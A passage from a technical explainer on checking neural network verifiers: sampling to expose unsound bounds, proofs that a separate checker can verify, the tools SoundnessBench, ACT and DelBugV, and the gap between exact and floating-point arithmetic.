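The false proof for g gives a lower bound of 0.15 on the margin. At x = −0.4 the margin is 0.07, which satisfies the property but contradicts the bound. Inputs with margins below 0.15 run from −0.75 to about −0.33 and make up 21% of the interval, while counterexamples make up 5%. Ten random samples would contradict the bound 90% of the time but include a counterexample only 41% of the time.

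The same comparison works for every neuron inside the network. If a verifier computes the range 0 to 1 for the middle neuron of g, a run at x = −0.7 gives that neuron the value −0.7, which shows that the range is wrong. A deep network has thousands of such ranges, and one run tests all of them, so a bug is less likely to go unnoticed. SoundnessBench's training hides errors in the final classification, but it isn't designed to keep the neurons inside a faulty range.

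ACT includes a check of this kind. According to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it compares sampled runs with its computed bounds to detect unsoundness in verifier implementations. The report doesn't say how many errors the check has found or whether it was active for the vision transformers.

Comparing a bound with samples can prove that the bound is wrong but not that it is right. A faulty range that leaves out only a small part of the true range may still contain all the samples.

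### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a "sat" answer by running the network on the submitted input. For an "unsat" answer, the verifier can write its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

The short proof for the three-neuron example f lists the cut at x = 0 and, for each half, the slope 0.4 for the lower line of the one unstable neuron. The checker confirms that the two halves cover [−1, 1], that each line lies below the ReLU, and that the terms add up to 1/5 on the left and 2/5 on the right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

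The checker's result does not depend on how the verifier found the cut or the slopes, whether by an attack, a learned rule or a guess. If the verifier had fixed the middle neuron as active and skipped the other side, the proof would list only [0, 1], and the checker would reject it because half of the interval is missing. The checker would also reject a step based on the average-pooling error, provided it handles that layer correctly. The user then has to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the verifier.

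Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods each work with a particular verifier, so they cannot test most of the others. Proofs can also become very large, because every subproblem at the end of the search needs its own entry and some searches create hundreds of thousands of subproblems. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition required proofs for "unsat" answers, but both competition reports name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

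Until then, when a test exposes a false proof, developers can use DelBugV, a debugging tool that Zhou and colleagues describe. It shrinks the network while keeping the error, so developers have a smaller case to examine.

Checked proofs would not remove the gap between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic a deployed network uses. A checker that uses exact fractions would accept a proof that the margin with the two large constants equals 0.5, but a 32-bit program that computes the margin from left to right would still return −0.5.
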